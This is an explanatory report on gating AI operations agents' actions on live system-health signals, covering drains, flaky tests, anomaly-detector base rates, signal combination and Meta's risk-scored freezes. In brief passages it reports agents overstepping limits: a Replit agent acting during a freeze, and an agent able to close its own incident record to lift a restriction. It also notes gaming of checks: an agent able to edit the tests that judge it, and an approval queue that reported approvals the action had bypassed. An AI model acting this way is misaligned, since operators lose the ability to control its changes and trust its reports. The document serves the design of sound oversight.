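# Gating autonomous agent actions on live signals of system health

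## What does it mean to gate an agent on system health?

Gating an agent on system health means making what it may do depend on the current condition of the software and machines it works on. An agent here is an AI model that carries out a task by using tools to run commands, edit configuration, restart servers or release a new version of a program. A gate is a check that runs before such an action takes effect. It lets the agent proceed while tests pass and error rates stay normal. Once tests fail or a disruption begins, the same action may need a person's approval or may be blocked. Engineers restricted human changes in this way long before agents existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from site reliability engineering (SRE), the discipline of keeping large online services running, which Google started more than twenty years ago.

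### What agents do in operations today

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes an operations agent's work using the example of a service that slows down just after a routine release. The agent looks up recent changes, runs a few queries that could distinguish between possible causes, and proposes a mitigation, an action that should end or reduce the harm. Any step that changes the system must then pass a set of checks.

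Some large companies already run agents that carry out changes as well as investigate. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes AI Operator, a Google agent that responds first when an alert fires. It pursues several lines of investigation in parallel, picks a mitigation, waits a set time to see whether the alert clears, and investigates again if it does not. It has run on thousands of incidents. A human engineer must accept its proposal for critical operations, but it acts alone in minor incidents. The AWS Ops Agent, from Amazon's cloud division, has less autonomy. It proposes an exact operation, its target and the steps for undoing it, and AWS lets nothing run until the customer approves. AWS's *What's new* log dates these directed actions to 25 August 2026, and those that create or modify resources are off by default. Microsoft's agent can run any command available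 in the command line for its Azure cloud, according to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*.

Published research is more cautious than these products. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 systems built on language models. Fourteen only advised, six investigated without changing anything, and two could make changes, but neither of those two had a controlled comparison from live operation. Bilal and colleagues counted thirteen operational systems, five of which drafted or executed limited changes, and found none that had tested the whole chain of proposal, independent verification, execution and rollback.

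### The reliability terms

Telemetry is the data a running system records about itself. It consists of metrics (numbers over time, such as requests per second), logs (written entries about events) and traces (the path of a single request through many services). A health signal is any information that helps judge whether the system is working properly, such as a telemetry reading, a test result or a declared incident.

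Whether a reading is bad depends on what the operators have promised. *The Site Reliability Workbook* (Beyer, Murphy and colleagues, 2018) defines a service level objective, or SLO, as "a target level for the reliability of your service". A typical SLO is that 99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, the amount of failure that the objective permits. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the budget is 43.2 minutes of full outage, which matches the monthly figure in Google's *Availability Table*. If only one request in ten fails, the same budget lasts 432 minutes.

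An incident is a disruption that someone has declared and that people or agents are working on. Zhao and colleagues define the word more broadly, as any interval in which the service violates an operational objective or credibly threatens to. The difference matters because a gate that checks only declared incidents would miss a problem during the minutes when users already see errors but nobody has opened a ticket.

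A rollback returns a system to an earlier version. Zhao and colleagues illustrate it with a payment service whose new release stores objects in memory and never discards them. Memory fills up, payments slow down, the checkout page keeps retrying, and the extra traffic pushes delays past the SLO. Restarting a server helps for a while, but rolling back removes the cause. Recovery is complete only when the SLO and the queues that built up behind the failure are back to an acceptable state.

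### The same action, three answers

To see what a gate adds, suppose an online shop serves one region from three groups of servers, each able to handle 1,000 requests per second. One group has a fault and fails 5% of the requests it receives. An agent asks to drain the faulty group, which means sending its traffic to the other two so engineers can repair it. Draining is routine, and the load balancer described in Google's *Managing Load* automatically drains traffic from failed clusters.

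Draining one group can overload the groups that remain. If n groups, each with capacity C, share the region's L requests per second, draining one raises the utilisation of the others to u = L / ((n − 1) × C). The shop's gate could allow a drain when u is below 70%, refuse it above 90%, and send anything in between to an engineer.

| Time | Requests per second in the region | Load on each remaining group | u | Answer |
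|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 a.m. | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | allow |
| 4 p.m. | 1,600 | 800 | 80% | ask a human |
| 8 p.m., regional peak | 2,400 | 1,200 | 120% | refuse |

At the peak, a drain would do far more damage than the fault it was meant to contain. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a similar case in which a cluster that can handle 1,000 requests per second receives 1,200 because a neighbouring cluster has failed. Its servers run out of resources and crash, and the rate of successful requests falls well below 1,000. Load balancers then send the traffic to other clusters, and the overload can spread through a whole service within a couple of minutes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also use the example of a drain, which may be harmless on an ordinary day but hazardous at a regional peak, to explain why Google checks the current risk before each agent action.

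A gate is a function g(a, ŝ) that takes a proposed action a and an estimate ŝ of the system's state, and returns one of three answers: allow, ask a human, or refuse. The gate has to use an estimate because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, an operational method never observes the state of a service directly, only a history of measurements, which may be incomplete, inaccurate or late.

Besides allowing or denying an action, a gate needs to be able to ask a person. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, argue that a plain safe-or-unsafe verdict merges two separate questions: whether an action is harmful in itself, and whether it suits the circumstances. The drain at 4 p.m. raises the second question. An engineer may know that a sale starts at five, or that traffic always falls on a public holiday, but a rule that can only allow or deny would be applied without that knowledge. *A Two-Dimensional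 Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to order the rules. Rules that deny come first, then rules that allow, and anything that matches neither, including situations nobody foresaw, goes to a person.

Chen and colleagues' own gate has the right outputs for the shop, but it receives no live reading of the system. It is a small language model that receives notes about the user, the task, the type of application, the earlier steps and the proposed action. Unless the agent had looked up the load in an earlier step, the gate could not distinguish the drain at 3 a.m. from the drain at 8 p.m.

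### The parts of a gate

The gate depends on several components, any of which can fail separately. In the shop, the signal is the count of requests that each group reports every minute. The estimate is what the gate computes from those counts, which includes the current value of u and perhaps a forecast for the next half hour, since a drain that is safe at 6 p.m. may not be safe at 7. The rule is the two thresholds, at 70% and 90%. The enforcement point is the component that carries out the answer. Here that would be the service holding the only credentials for the load balancer, so that a refused drain cannot happen by another route.

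The remaining part is the condition for reopening, which designers can easily overlook. It may not be safe to let the agent act again as soon as the reading drops back under the line that closed the gate, because a level that was safe before a failure may be unsafe after it. *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a service that was healthy at 10,000 requests per second and began to collapse at 11,000. It will almost certainly not recover at 9,000, because most of its servers are down and the few that restart meet the full load at once. If only a tenth of them are healthy, traffic has to fall to about 1,000. Google's example is about overloaded servers, but the same reasoning applies to gates. The shop could require u to stay below 60% for fifteen minutes before it lifts a refusal. The gap between 60% and 90% also keeps the gate from flipping back and forth when traffic hovers near the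 upper line.

### Permissions and instructions are something else

Most controls on agents today don't depend on the system's current health. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that manage clusters of servers, sorts tools by how much harm they can do and sets rules for their use in each environment. Agents may read anything. They can make changes automatically in development but need approval in production, where they may not delete anything. These rules are sensible and prevent a good deal of damage, but they require a human to approve draining the shop's live servers both at 3 a.m., when it is safe, and at 8 p.m., when it is risky. An engineer would have to get up to approve the safe drain, and the engineer on duty at 8 p.m. would have no warning of the risk.

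Microsoft's *Run modes* come slightly closer. Permissions determine what Microsoft's agent can reach, and a separate run mode determines whether it asks before acting. Customers set the mode in advance for each trigger. By default, the agent asks for approval on work that starts from an incident but runs scheduled tasks without asking, so an incident brings more supervision to the work it triggers. But a scheduled restart that is set to run autonomously keeps that setting even if an unrelated incident opens a minute before the restart.

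A health gate applies in addition to an agent's permissions. Bilal and colleagues define a level of autonomy by the tools an agent may use to read, the tools it may use to write, and the gates it cannot bypass. Under this definition, the agent needs both permission to drain and a passing health check at that moment.

A rule in the agent's instructions, such as "do not drain servers when traffic is high", is easier to add than a gate, but it relies on the agent to look up the traffic, interpret the figure correctly, remember the rule many steps later and choose to follow it. If any of that fails, the drain goes ahead. Bilal and colleagues similarly argue that documents listing an agent's obligations record those duties without enforcing them. Even a control that looks like enforcement may not enforce anything. A practitioner's account in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes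 a queue built to hold an agent's actions until a person approved them. The system could report that an approval existed even though the action had bypassed the person.

### Whose health?

So far "health" has meant the condition of the system the agent acts on, here the servers' load and error rates. A gate may need to check two other things.

System health also includes the health of the services that the system depends on. Suppose that at 3 a.m. the two remaining groups share a database with an open incident, while the faulty group uses a separate copy. Draining the faulty group would raise traffic to the shared database from 667 to 1,000 requests per second, even though the drain is safe according to the load figures. Dependencies also complicate diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues note that retries and queues can make a component affected by a fault look more abnormal than the component that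 caused it. An agent may therefore ask to drain a group whose only problem is a slow dependency.

The other is the agent's own record. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* includes a circuit breaker, a component that halts actions after repeated failures. It trips after several failed repairs of the same object, several refusals by policy, or a change that did not improve the reading that prompted it, and then hands the incident to a human. If the shop's agent has already drained and restored the faulty group twice tonight and the errors persist, a third request should go to an engineer, even if the other servers are idle.

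Writers on agents do not always distinguish these meanings. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, describes escalation triggers, which let an agent run by itself "under normal conditions" and stop it when risk signals appear. Its examples of these signals are sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence. These all concern the action or the agent, so an agent could trigger none of them while the system around it was failing.

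### The false stop and the false go

A gate works from an estimate of the system's state, so it can block an action that would have been safe (a false stop) or permit one that the true state should have ruled out (a false go).

The shop's gate can refuse a safe drain or allow a harmful one without any change to its rule. One night a software fault counts every request twice, so the gate computes u as 100% when it is really 50% and refuses a harmless drain. On another evening the program that collects the counts has hung, and the last reading, 1,300 requests per second, is 40 minutes old. The gate computes 65% and allows the drain. But traffic has since climbed to 2,100 requests per second, so each remaining group receives 1,050 and the region goes down.

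The harm from a wrong decision depends on the fault the agent was trying to repair. If the region stays down for 20 minutes, the false go uses 46% of a monthly budget of 43.2 minutes. The faulty group carries a third of the traffic and fails 5% of it, so an hour's false stop is equivalent to one minute of full outage, a twentieth of the harm from the false go. If the group were failing every request, an hour's false stop would be equivalent to 20 minutes of full outage, the same as the false go.

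Asking a human reduces the harm of a false stop, since an engineer who approves within five minutes limits the delay to five minutes. But *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* warns of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests click "approve" by reflex. A gate that asks too often can therefore produce false goes that a person has approved.

Chen and colleagues measured similar errors on 1,436 test cases. Their over-ask rate is the share of actions fit to run that the gate sent to a human, and their under-ask rate is the share of actions needing a human that ran without one. Their trained model scored about 5% on both. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model without that training, had an over-ask rate of 3.7% because it rarely asked at all, and its under-ask rate was nearly 58%. These rates measure agreement with labels that two language models assigned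 and the researchers checked. They don't measure how often a health gate would misjudge a region's load.

In the same experiments, Chen and colleagues could lower either rate by moving a single threshold, but this raised the other. The setting with the smallest total error was stricter for a password store than for a ticketing system. The shop faces the same trade-off. If it had lowered its "allow" line from 70% to 60%, the stale reading of 65% would have sent the request to an engineer, but so would every accurate reading in that range. Sending every request to an engineer when the latest count is more than five minutes old would also have caught the stale reading, and would add no questions on days when the collector works.

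## Which signals show that a system is healthy, and how far can each be trusted?

The online shop's gate relied on one signal, so a single fault in counting requests could mislead it. A gate can also use automated tests, error and latency metrics, anomaly detectors, declared incidents, the state of other services and user complaints. All of these miss some faults and react late to others, and some are much easier to alter than others.

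### Automated tests

An automated test runs software on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For an agent that writes code, tests are the earliest health signal, because they can run before a change reaches any user. But they cover only what somebody thought to check, and they usually run on test machines without live traffic. The payment service whose new release slowly filled its memory could have passed every test that lasted less than an hour.

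The latest passing test results can also describe older code than the current version. Google runs a limited set of tests before a change enters its shared code and the rest afterwards, in large batches. Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues (2025) report in *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* that these batches take one to two hours to reveal that a change has broken a test. They cut the median delay from 107 to 37 minutes by also running, about every 20 minutes, the 25% of tests that a prediction model ranked most likely to break.

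Anyone who can change the code can usually change its tests too, including a coding agent whose work the tests are meant to check.

### Flaky tests

A flaky test passes on one run and fails on another although the code is the same. Berndt, Bach and Baltes (2026), in *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System*, used language models to sort 559 reports of repaired flaky tests in SAP HANA, a commercial database, by cause. The most common cause, at 23%, was concurrency, where the result depends on which of several simultaneous operations finishes first. Timeouts caused another 16%. These can happen because the test machine is busy or slow, in which case the failure is little evidence of a problem in the code. But 6% of the reports came from defects in the database itself, so some "flaky" failures are real bugs that appear only now and then.

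The best-known rates are ten years old. Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, reported that 1.5% of Google's test runs gave a flaky result, and that 84% of the changes from pass to fail involved a flaky test. Newer figures vary widely:

- Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data*, examined 1,065 test failures over 50 months in JabRef, an open-source program for managing references. More than 90% were flaky.
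- Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, collected 4.9 million builds (automated runs that compile and test code) from 1,960 Java projects in 2023 and 2024. Developers had rerun 52,610 of them, and 67.73% of those changed outcome without any change to the code. About half of the projects had at least one such build.
- Atlassian's *Taming Test Flakiness* attributes up to 21% of failed builds on the main branch of one large code base to flaky tests, and about 15% of failures in another.

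The JabRef and Atlassian figures are shares of failures, so they can be used directly to estimate how often a gate that closes on a failed test would be wrong. Ge and Zhang's 67.73% can't be used this way because developers mostly rerun builds they already suspect. The share of failures that are flaky ranges from 15% to over 90%, so a team has to measure its own rate before it lets a failed test stop an agent.

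The chance of a false failure also grows quickly with the number of tests. Micco put the average Google project at about 1,000 tests, all of which had to pass before a release. At a flaky rate of 1.5%, about fifteen of them would fail on a typical run with nothing wrong. Even if each test failed falsely only once in 10,000 runs, independently of the others, a gate that required all 1,000 to pass would close for no reason on 9.5% of runs.

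The usual remedy for flaky tests is to rerun any test that fails. *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026) describes a rule that reruns a failed test three times and counts it as successful if any rerun passes. This removes most false stops, but it also lets real faults through. If a bug makes a test fail in 30% of runs, the gate closes only when the test fails four times in a row, which has a 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, chance of happening.

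Reruns also delay results. Google let developers mark a test as flaky so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row, and Micco calculated that a 15-minute test would then take 45 minutes to reveal a real breakage. In Ge and Zhang's data, the median wait for a final result was two hours for builds that developers reran, compared with two minutes for the others. Of their 35,634 flaky builds, 10,406 (29%) needed at least two reruns before the outcome changed.

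An agent that tries to save effort by dismissing a test failure as flaky after reading the code and log will often be guessing. In *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?*, Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues (2026) rebuilt published detectors that predict flakiness from a test's source code. Once they corrected the labels and tested on projects absent from the training data, the detectors did no better than always giving the same answer. They also collected 86 tests that had both passed and failed on the same version of the code. The code and log together pointed to a cause for only 42% of them.

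Another option is to quarantine flaky tests. Atlassian's tool removes a known flaky test from the checks that block a build, keeps running it elsewhere, and restores it once its results have been consistent for a period. A list of quarantined tests stays useful for a while because flaky tests persist. *Qiskit Terra*, a quantum-computing library, had 62 flaky tests over 23 releases, and 52 of them were flaky in more than one release, according to *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025). But a quarantined test can no longer block a bad change, and Micco warned that quarantine could easily mask a real bug.

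### Error and latency metrics

Error rates and response times are the most direct evidence that users are getting what the operators promised, because they describe the live service and a service-level objective (SLO) normally refers to them. They also arrive quickly. A large system may have thousands of metrics that each produce a reading every second, according to a survey of research on language models in IT operations (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025).

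The delay comes mostly from averaging. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft monitor that opens an incident when more than 4% of calls fail over the past 60 minutes. If traffic is steady and no calls were failing before, a complete outage crosses that threshold after 2.4 minutes, which is 4% of 60. A fault that breaks 20% of calls takes 12 minutes, and one that breaks 5% takes 48. A gate tied to this monitor would let an agent keep making changes for those 48 minutes. A shorter window would react sooner, but a brief burst of errors could then close the gate.

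Sayali Patil, an engineer who has worked at Cisco and Splunk, argues in a guest post for VentureBeat that a gate for agents should watch the trend in p99 latency, the response time that 99% of requests stay within. A service whose p99 latency has risen for forty minutes has less room to absorb a restart by an agent than one whose latency has held steady at the same value.

Zhang and colleagues note that systems often lose metric data in transmission or storage, and that a missing value does not necessarily mean a fault. It doesn't show that the system is healthy either. A gate that treats missing data as zero errors will allow actions when the monitoring fails, but treating every gap as an outage would block them whenever a collector restarts. When data is missing, it is safer to send risky actions to a person, as with the shop's stale count.

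Metrics also miss answers that are wrong but arrive on time. In the Microsoft data, people rather than monitors detected 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Chen, Yan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to services still in development or preview, and partly to monitors adapted from older kinds of service, which did not check the quality of a model's answers. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) found that no alert had fired in 19 of 36 public AI incidents (53%). The general rate is probably lower, because these incidents all involved documented harm and so may over-represent failures that continued unnoticed. Even so, an agent could spread a fault that produces wrong answers through a whole service while every error rate stayed normal.

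These readings come from the service itself and from any program with permission to send telemetry, so an agent that can edit the service's code or monitoring configuration can change them. Outsiders may also be able to forge some of them.

### Anomaly detectors and the base rate

An anomaly detector learns or assumes a normal pattern and raises an alarm when a reading departs from it, so it can catch faults that nobody wrote a rule for. But unusual behaviour is common in a large system, and much of it is harmless. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report from Google that statistical anomalies in noisy production metrics often do not match any harm to users, because a detector can flag a new feature or an ordinary shift in traffic as a failure. Comparing canary servers, which received a change, with servers that did not avoids part of this problem, since a shift in traffic affects both groups.

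Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when incidents are rare. Suppose a system has incidents for a total of one hour a week, and a detector that checks it every minute raises an alarm in 95% of incident minutes and 1% of healthy ones. In an average week, the detector would raise about 57 true alarms and 100 false ones.

- A week has 10,080 minutes, of which 60 are incident minutes and 10,020 are healthy.
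- The detector raises an alarm in 95% of the 60, which is 57 minutes.
- It also raises an alarm in 1% of the 10,020, which is about 100 minutes.
- Of the 157 minutes with an alarm, 57 are real, or 36%.

A gate that closed on every alarm would therefore be wrong nearly two times out of three. Even if the detector caught all 60 incident minutes, only 37.5% of alarmed minutes would be real incidents. To raise that to 90%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.06%, or about six minutes a week. The problem is worse in a more reliable system. With one hour of incident a month, the same detector would be right in only 12% of alarmed minutes.

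The alarm still raises the probability of an incident from 0.6% to 36%. That is enough to justify asking an engineer before a risky action, but seldom enough to justify refusing a rollback that might end the incident. The absence of an alarm is much stronger evidence of health than an alarm is of an incident, since only 3 of the 9,923 minutes without an alarm fall within an incident.

Real detectors may not achieve even the 1% false-alarm rate in this example. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors that interrupt a robot when they predict that its task will fail. On one robot-control model, a monitor set to a false-alarm rate of 5% produced 7.25% on new tasks, but interrupting the robot would have been worthwhile only at 1.01% or less. On a second model, the limit was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%. The same comparison applies to software agents, though the acceptable rate may differ because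 it depends on how much harm each unnecessary stop does.

Simple alert rules with fixed thresholds can be just as noisy. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) studied nine days of alerts from more than 200 systems at a large internet company. Over 70% of the systems fired at least 200 alerts a minute on average, and some produced tens of thousands a day without any failure. Some thresholds were so low that normal variation crossed them, and routine restarts set off the same flood of alerts every night. If a gate in such a system closed whenever any alert was open, the agent could never act.

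### Declared incidents

A declared incident also reflects a judgement that the problem matters. In the Microsoft data, false alarms made up 3.8% of incidents in ordinary cloud services and 11.0% in generative AI services. These figures are based on incidents and the detector's are based on alarmed minutes, so they are not directly comparable, but they suggest that an open incident is a much better reason to stop an agent than a single anomaly.

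The drawback of incident records is that they lag behind faults. Someone has to notice the fault, decide that it is serious and open a record, unless a monitor does so automatically. The record can also stay open after the fault is fixed. If an engineer fixes a service at 2 a.m. and closes the record at 9 a.m., a gate that checks only for open incidents will wrongly block actions for seven hours.

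An incident record also gives little information about which actions are dangerous. An incident in the shop's email service is no reason to stop a database repair, so the gate must check which services the record covers. Any person or program with permission to open or close incidents can change this signal. An agent that handles incidents often needs that permission, so it could lift its own restriction by closing the record.

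### The state of dependencies

Patil calls the load on dependencies the signal that teams most often miss. She describes an agent that restarted a slow service, which was reasonable given its readings. At the time, three other services were handling peak traffic, a database was rebuilding an index, and 87% of the connections in a shared pool were in use. The restart set off a rush of requests to the recovering service, and the failure spread. She gives no count of such cases, so her post is better evidence that a restart can spread a failure this way than that teams miss this signal most often.

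A gate that checks dependencies needs a current map of them. Patil points out that a map drawn before last month's changes may omit a service that now matters, with no sign that it is missing. Traces of recent requests can provide a more current map, but Zhang and colleagues note that traces go missing when the monitoring infrastructure fails. A dependency that appears in no recent trace can look as if it does not exist.

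Spare capacity can also disappear between the check and the action. If two agents find the connection pool at 87% and each plans a restart that would use another 10%, both checks pass and the pool overflows. Patil proposes keeping a shared record of spare capacity and deducting what each approved action will use.

When an outside supplier runs a service, its status page is one signal of the service's health, but operators rarely publish every failure, according to *Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025). Twitter's page disappeared after the company went private in 2022. Counting one's own failed calls to the service gives an earlier signal, and doesn't depend on when the supplier announces a problem.

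### Reports from users

Complaints can reveal faults that no metric covers, such as a wrong price or a search that leaves out half the results. Google built Detectr to find outages from them. As Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe it, Detectr collects posts from social media, customer support, product forums and other sources, and processes them with the company's Gemini models in four steps:

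1. It removes irrelevant posts and sorts the rest into categories.
2. It groups related reports that may describe the same outage.
3. It discards groups that look like noise.
4. It writes a structured report for the team responsible.

The number of related complaints indicates how serious the problem is. Detectr's designers also expect complaints to be less noisy than metrics, because writing a complaint takes effort. Teams in Google's Cloud, Ads, YouTube and Search divisions use Detectr, and engineers learned of many outages mainly through it. Google credits it with cutting the effect on customers by hundreds of hours in total. Google doesn't report how often Detectr raises false alarms or what share of outages it misses, so these results support using it as a backstop, as Google describes it, but don't show whether its reports should stop an agent automatically.

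User reports depend on users being awake. Talluri and colleagues trace a GitHub outage on 13 July 2020. GitHub's engineers began investigating at 4:06 a.m. UTC and had found the cause by 5:53. Nobody reported a problem at first, because it was early morning in Europe and late evening in the United States. Reports rose as the morning went on and fell as the repair neared its end. A gate that relied on user reports would have stayed open at the start of an outage that GitHub classed as major.

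The number of reports also has to be compared with what is normal for that hour. Talluri and colleagues remove daily patterns and long-term trends from the reports before looking for peaks. Anyone with an account can add to the count, so this is the easiest signal for an outsider to influence.

### Combining signals

A gate that uses several signals needs a rule for when they disagree. An "any" rule closes the gate if at least one signal is bad. It misses fewer incidents, but a false alarm from any one signal closes the gate. An "all" rule closes the gate only if every signal is bad, which prevents most false stops but misses more incidents.

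If two detectors have the same accuracy as before (95% detection and 1% false alarms) and their errors are independent, an "any" rule misses an incident minute only when both detectors miss it, which happens in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of incident minutes. An "all" rule gives a false alarm only when both detectors do, in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of healthy minutes. The table shows the results of each rule for a week with one hour of incident. The last two rows assume a correlation of 0.3 between the detectors' errors, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means they always err together.

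| Rule | Incident minutes missed | False-alarm minutes | Share of alarmed minutes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 3.0 | 100 | 36% |
| Any of two, independent | 0.15 | 199 | 23% |
| Both of two, independent | 5.9 | 1 | 98% |
| Any of two, correlated | 1.0 | 170 | 26% |
| Both of two, correlated | 5.0 | 31 | 64% |

If the two alarms' errors are independent, requiring both alarms removes 99 of 100 false-alarm minutes and misses only about three more incident minutes. A modest correlation between the errors brings back 30 of those false-alarm minutes. It also makes the "any" rule miss almost seven times as many incident minutes as multiplying the miss rates would predict.

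Errors in real systems often share a cause. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) analysed 10,000 runs of the test suites of 24 Java projects and found that 75% of the 810 flaky tests belonged to groups that tended to fail together, averaging 13.5 tests each. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same flaky checks in several projects of OpenStack, a family of open-source cloud programs that share test infrastructure. About 55% of OpenStack's projects were affected. One test failed 201 times across 16 projects, and developers suspected a change in a single library that they all used. The red results in those 16 projects therefore amounted to one observation rather than strong evidence of a widespread fault.

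Failures caused by real faults also cluster. In three months of Google data, Kondareddy and colleagues counted 7.7 million failing targets (units that the company builds or tests) from about 20,000 faulty changes, or 385 failures per change. The number of failures therefore depends more on how widely code is used than on how many things are wrong. Google's automatic rollback requires at least ten failing targets, but it first reruns them at different versions to establish that the same change broke each one. In a manual check of more than 250 changes that the system had rolled back, five had not caused the failures. Counting ten failing tests without these reruns would be much weaker evidence, because one network fault could cause more than ten failures in an average group in the Java projects.

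A rule that blocks actions when any signal is in alarm becomes unusable when the list of signals is long. If fifty independent detectors each give a false alarm 1% of the time, at least one will be in alarm 39% of the time in a healthy system. Statisticians often apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of detectors. In 30-day simulations of monitors for machine-learning systems, *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found that the correction cut false alarms substantially but often made the monitors worse at detecting real changes.

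A gate with three possible outcomes can use both rules. In the shop, the gate could send a risky action to an engineer on one bad signal and refuse it on two. The second signal should come from a different source. An error-rate threshold and an anomaly detector that reads the same error rate will both fail when the collector hangs. Failed calls counted at the load balancer and customer complaints are a better pair because they share little machinery. The table below compares the signals on that basis.

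| Signal | Speed | What it covers | What it misses | Exposure to tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Minutes to hours; reruns add more | Behaviour that someone wrote a check for | Live traffic, failing hardware, rare timing faults | High if the agent can edit the tests |
| Error and latency metrics | Seconds to collect, minutes to cross a threshold | Failed and slow requests | Wrong answers that arrive on time | Medium: the service and any permitted sender of telemetry |
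| Anomaly detectors | Usually minutes | Unusual readings, including unforeseen faults | Faults that resemble normal variation | Medium: same data as metrics, plus the detector's settings |
| Declared incidents | Minutes to hours | Faults that a person or monitor judged serious | Faults that nobody has noticed yet | Low if only staff can close them, high if the agent can |
| State of dependencies | Minutes for internal services; suppliers may announce late or never | Faults and spare capacity in other services | Dependencies absent from the map | Low to medium: mostly in the hands of other teams and suppliers |
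| Reports from users | Minutes to hours, slower at night | Harm that people notice, including wrong answers | Faults that users have not yet met | High: anyone with an account |

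## What do deployment freezes teach about stopping change when risk is high?

A deployment freeze is a period in which an organisation forbids or restricts changes to its live system because changes can break it. Every health signal can be late or wrong, but the simplest freeze depends only on a date. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) describes freezes as one of the oldest ways to control software quality. At Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, code changes are the largest cause of severe incidents, and configuration changes are another large cause (Meta, 2025).

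Deployment freezes date from when companies shipped software on tapes and discs. A faulty release was expensive to correct, so developers made only critical fixes while testers worked on an otherwise unchanging version. Online services release much more often. At Meta, everybody changes one shared version of the code, so a freeze holds up most developers and can last only a short time.

### Calendar freezes and event-triggered freezes

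A calendar freeze starts and ends on dates chosen in advance. Mockus and colleagues found two main reasons for these freezes at Meta. More people use the service during holidays and special events, so an outage does more harm. Fewer engineers work at weekends, so an outage disrupts the time off of those who have to fix it. A change is no more likely to fail at these times than on an ordinary day, and a weekend freeze mostly postpones an outage until engineers are back at work.

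An event-triggered freeze starts after a problem such as a serious incident, a run of outages or a service using up its error budget. It responds to evidence that the system is in worse condition than usual, so it is only as reliable as that evidence. A calendar freeze runs on fixed dates, so a broken metrics collector can't affect it, but it also won't stop changes when a database starts to fail outside those dates.

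In their simplest form, both kinds of freeze apply to every change, from a spelling correction to a rewrite of the payment system. They also stop nothing unless a tool enforces them, as a Replit coding agent showed when it acted during a freeze. Meta built a tool that blocked every change during a freeze unless its author obtained an exception. Engineers objected that it also held up changes to internal tools that could not have caused an outage for users.

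### From a release team's judgement to a risk score

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages in Meta's freezes. At first, a release team decided which changes could be released, but the company outgrew this. Next, experts in each area listed the file paths they considered dangerous, and Meta froze changes to those files. Finally, a statistical model scored each change by how likely it was to cause a severe incident, and Meta held back only changes that scored above a threshold.

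Mockus and colleagues compared the experts' lists with two models on past data. The lists would have held back 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of the outages that changes caused. Holding back the same share at random would have caught about 27%, so the experts did only modestly better than chance. A model that scored each file would have caught 56% of outages while holding back the same number of changes. A model that scored the whole change, including its author and reviewers, would have caught 60.8%.

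The strongest predictor in both models was whether an earlier change to the same file had caused an outage. Some other results were counterintuitive. For example, files with more test coverage appeared riskier in the second model, probably because engineers write more tests for code that already worries them. Meta could not deploy a model that seemed to discourage testing, so it chose other predictors that worked about as well and encouraged sensible practices.

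A score also lets Meta vary how strict a freeze is. Abreu and colleagues describe three levels, which hold back the riskiest 5%, 10% or 50% of changes. They tested several models on 181,052 changes from one part of the company, 305 of which had caused severe incidents. The table shows the results for the logistic regression then in use and for the best language model, which they had trained on past changes. The last column is calculated from their figures.

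| Level | Changes held back | Outages caught, regression | Outages caught, language model | Changes held back per outage caught, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend | 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 113 |
| Yellow (medium impact on users) | 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 140 |
| Red (high impact on users) | 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 335 |

Even the better model holds back more than a hundred harmless changes for each harmful one, because only about two changes in a thousand cause an outage. Anomaly detectors have the same base-rate problem. Holding back so many harmless changes is tolerable if an engineer only has to look again or wait until Monday, but it would be much harder to justify if the gate rejected them for good.

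Meta's levels follow the calendar, but a gate for agents could set them from health signals instead. The online shop might hold back the riskiest 5% of an agent's changes on a normal day and 50% while an incident is open. This would give the gate the two inputs it needs, a risk score for the action and a level that reflects the system's condition. Meta's results don't show how well this would work, because its models learned from changes in general, not specifically from those made during incidents.

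The results from live use are encouraging but not conclusive. In the winter freeze of 2023, Meta held back 16% of changes. Mockus and colleagues report that 42% more changes entered the shared code than in the previous winter, and that there were 52% fewer outages. So outages per change fell by about two thirds. Other things at Meta may have changed between the two winters, and no group of teams kept the old freeze for comparison. Still, the figures suggest that letting more changes through need not cause more outages.

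*A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta has since moved away from blanket freezes. During one partner event in 2024, its engineers made more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with what Meta calls "minimal production impact". At the usual rate of two outages per thousand changes, 10,000 changes picked at random would have caused about 20 outages. Meta doesn't say how many outages the selected changes caused, so it isn't clear how far below 20 the number was.

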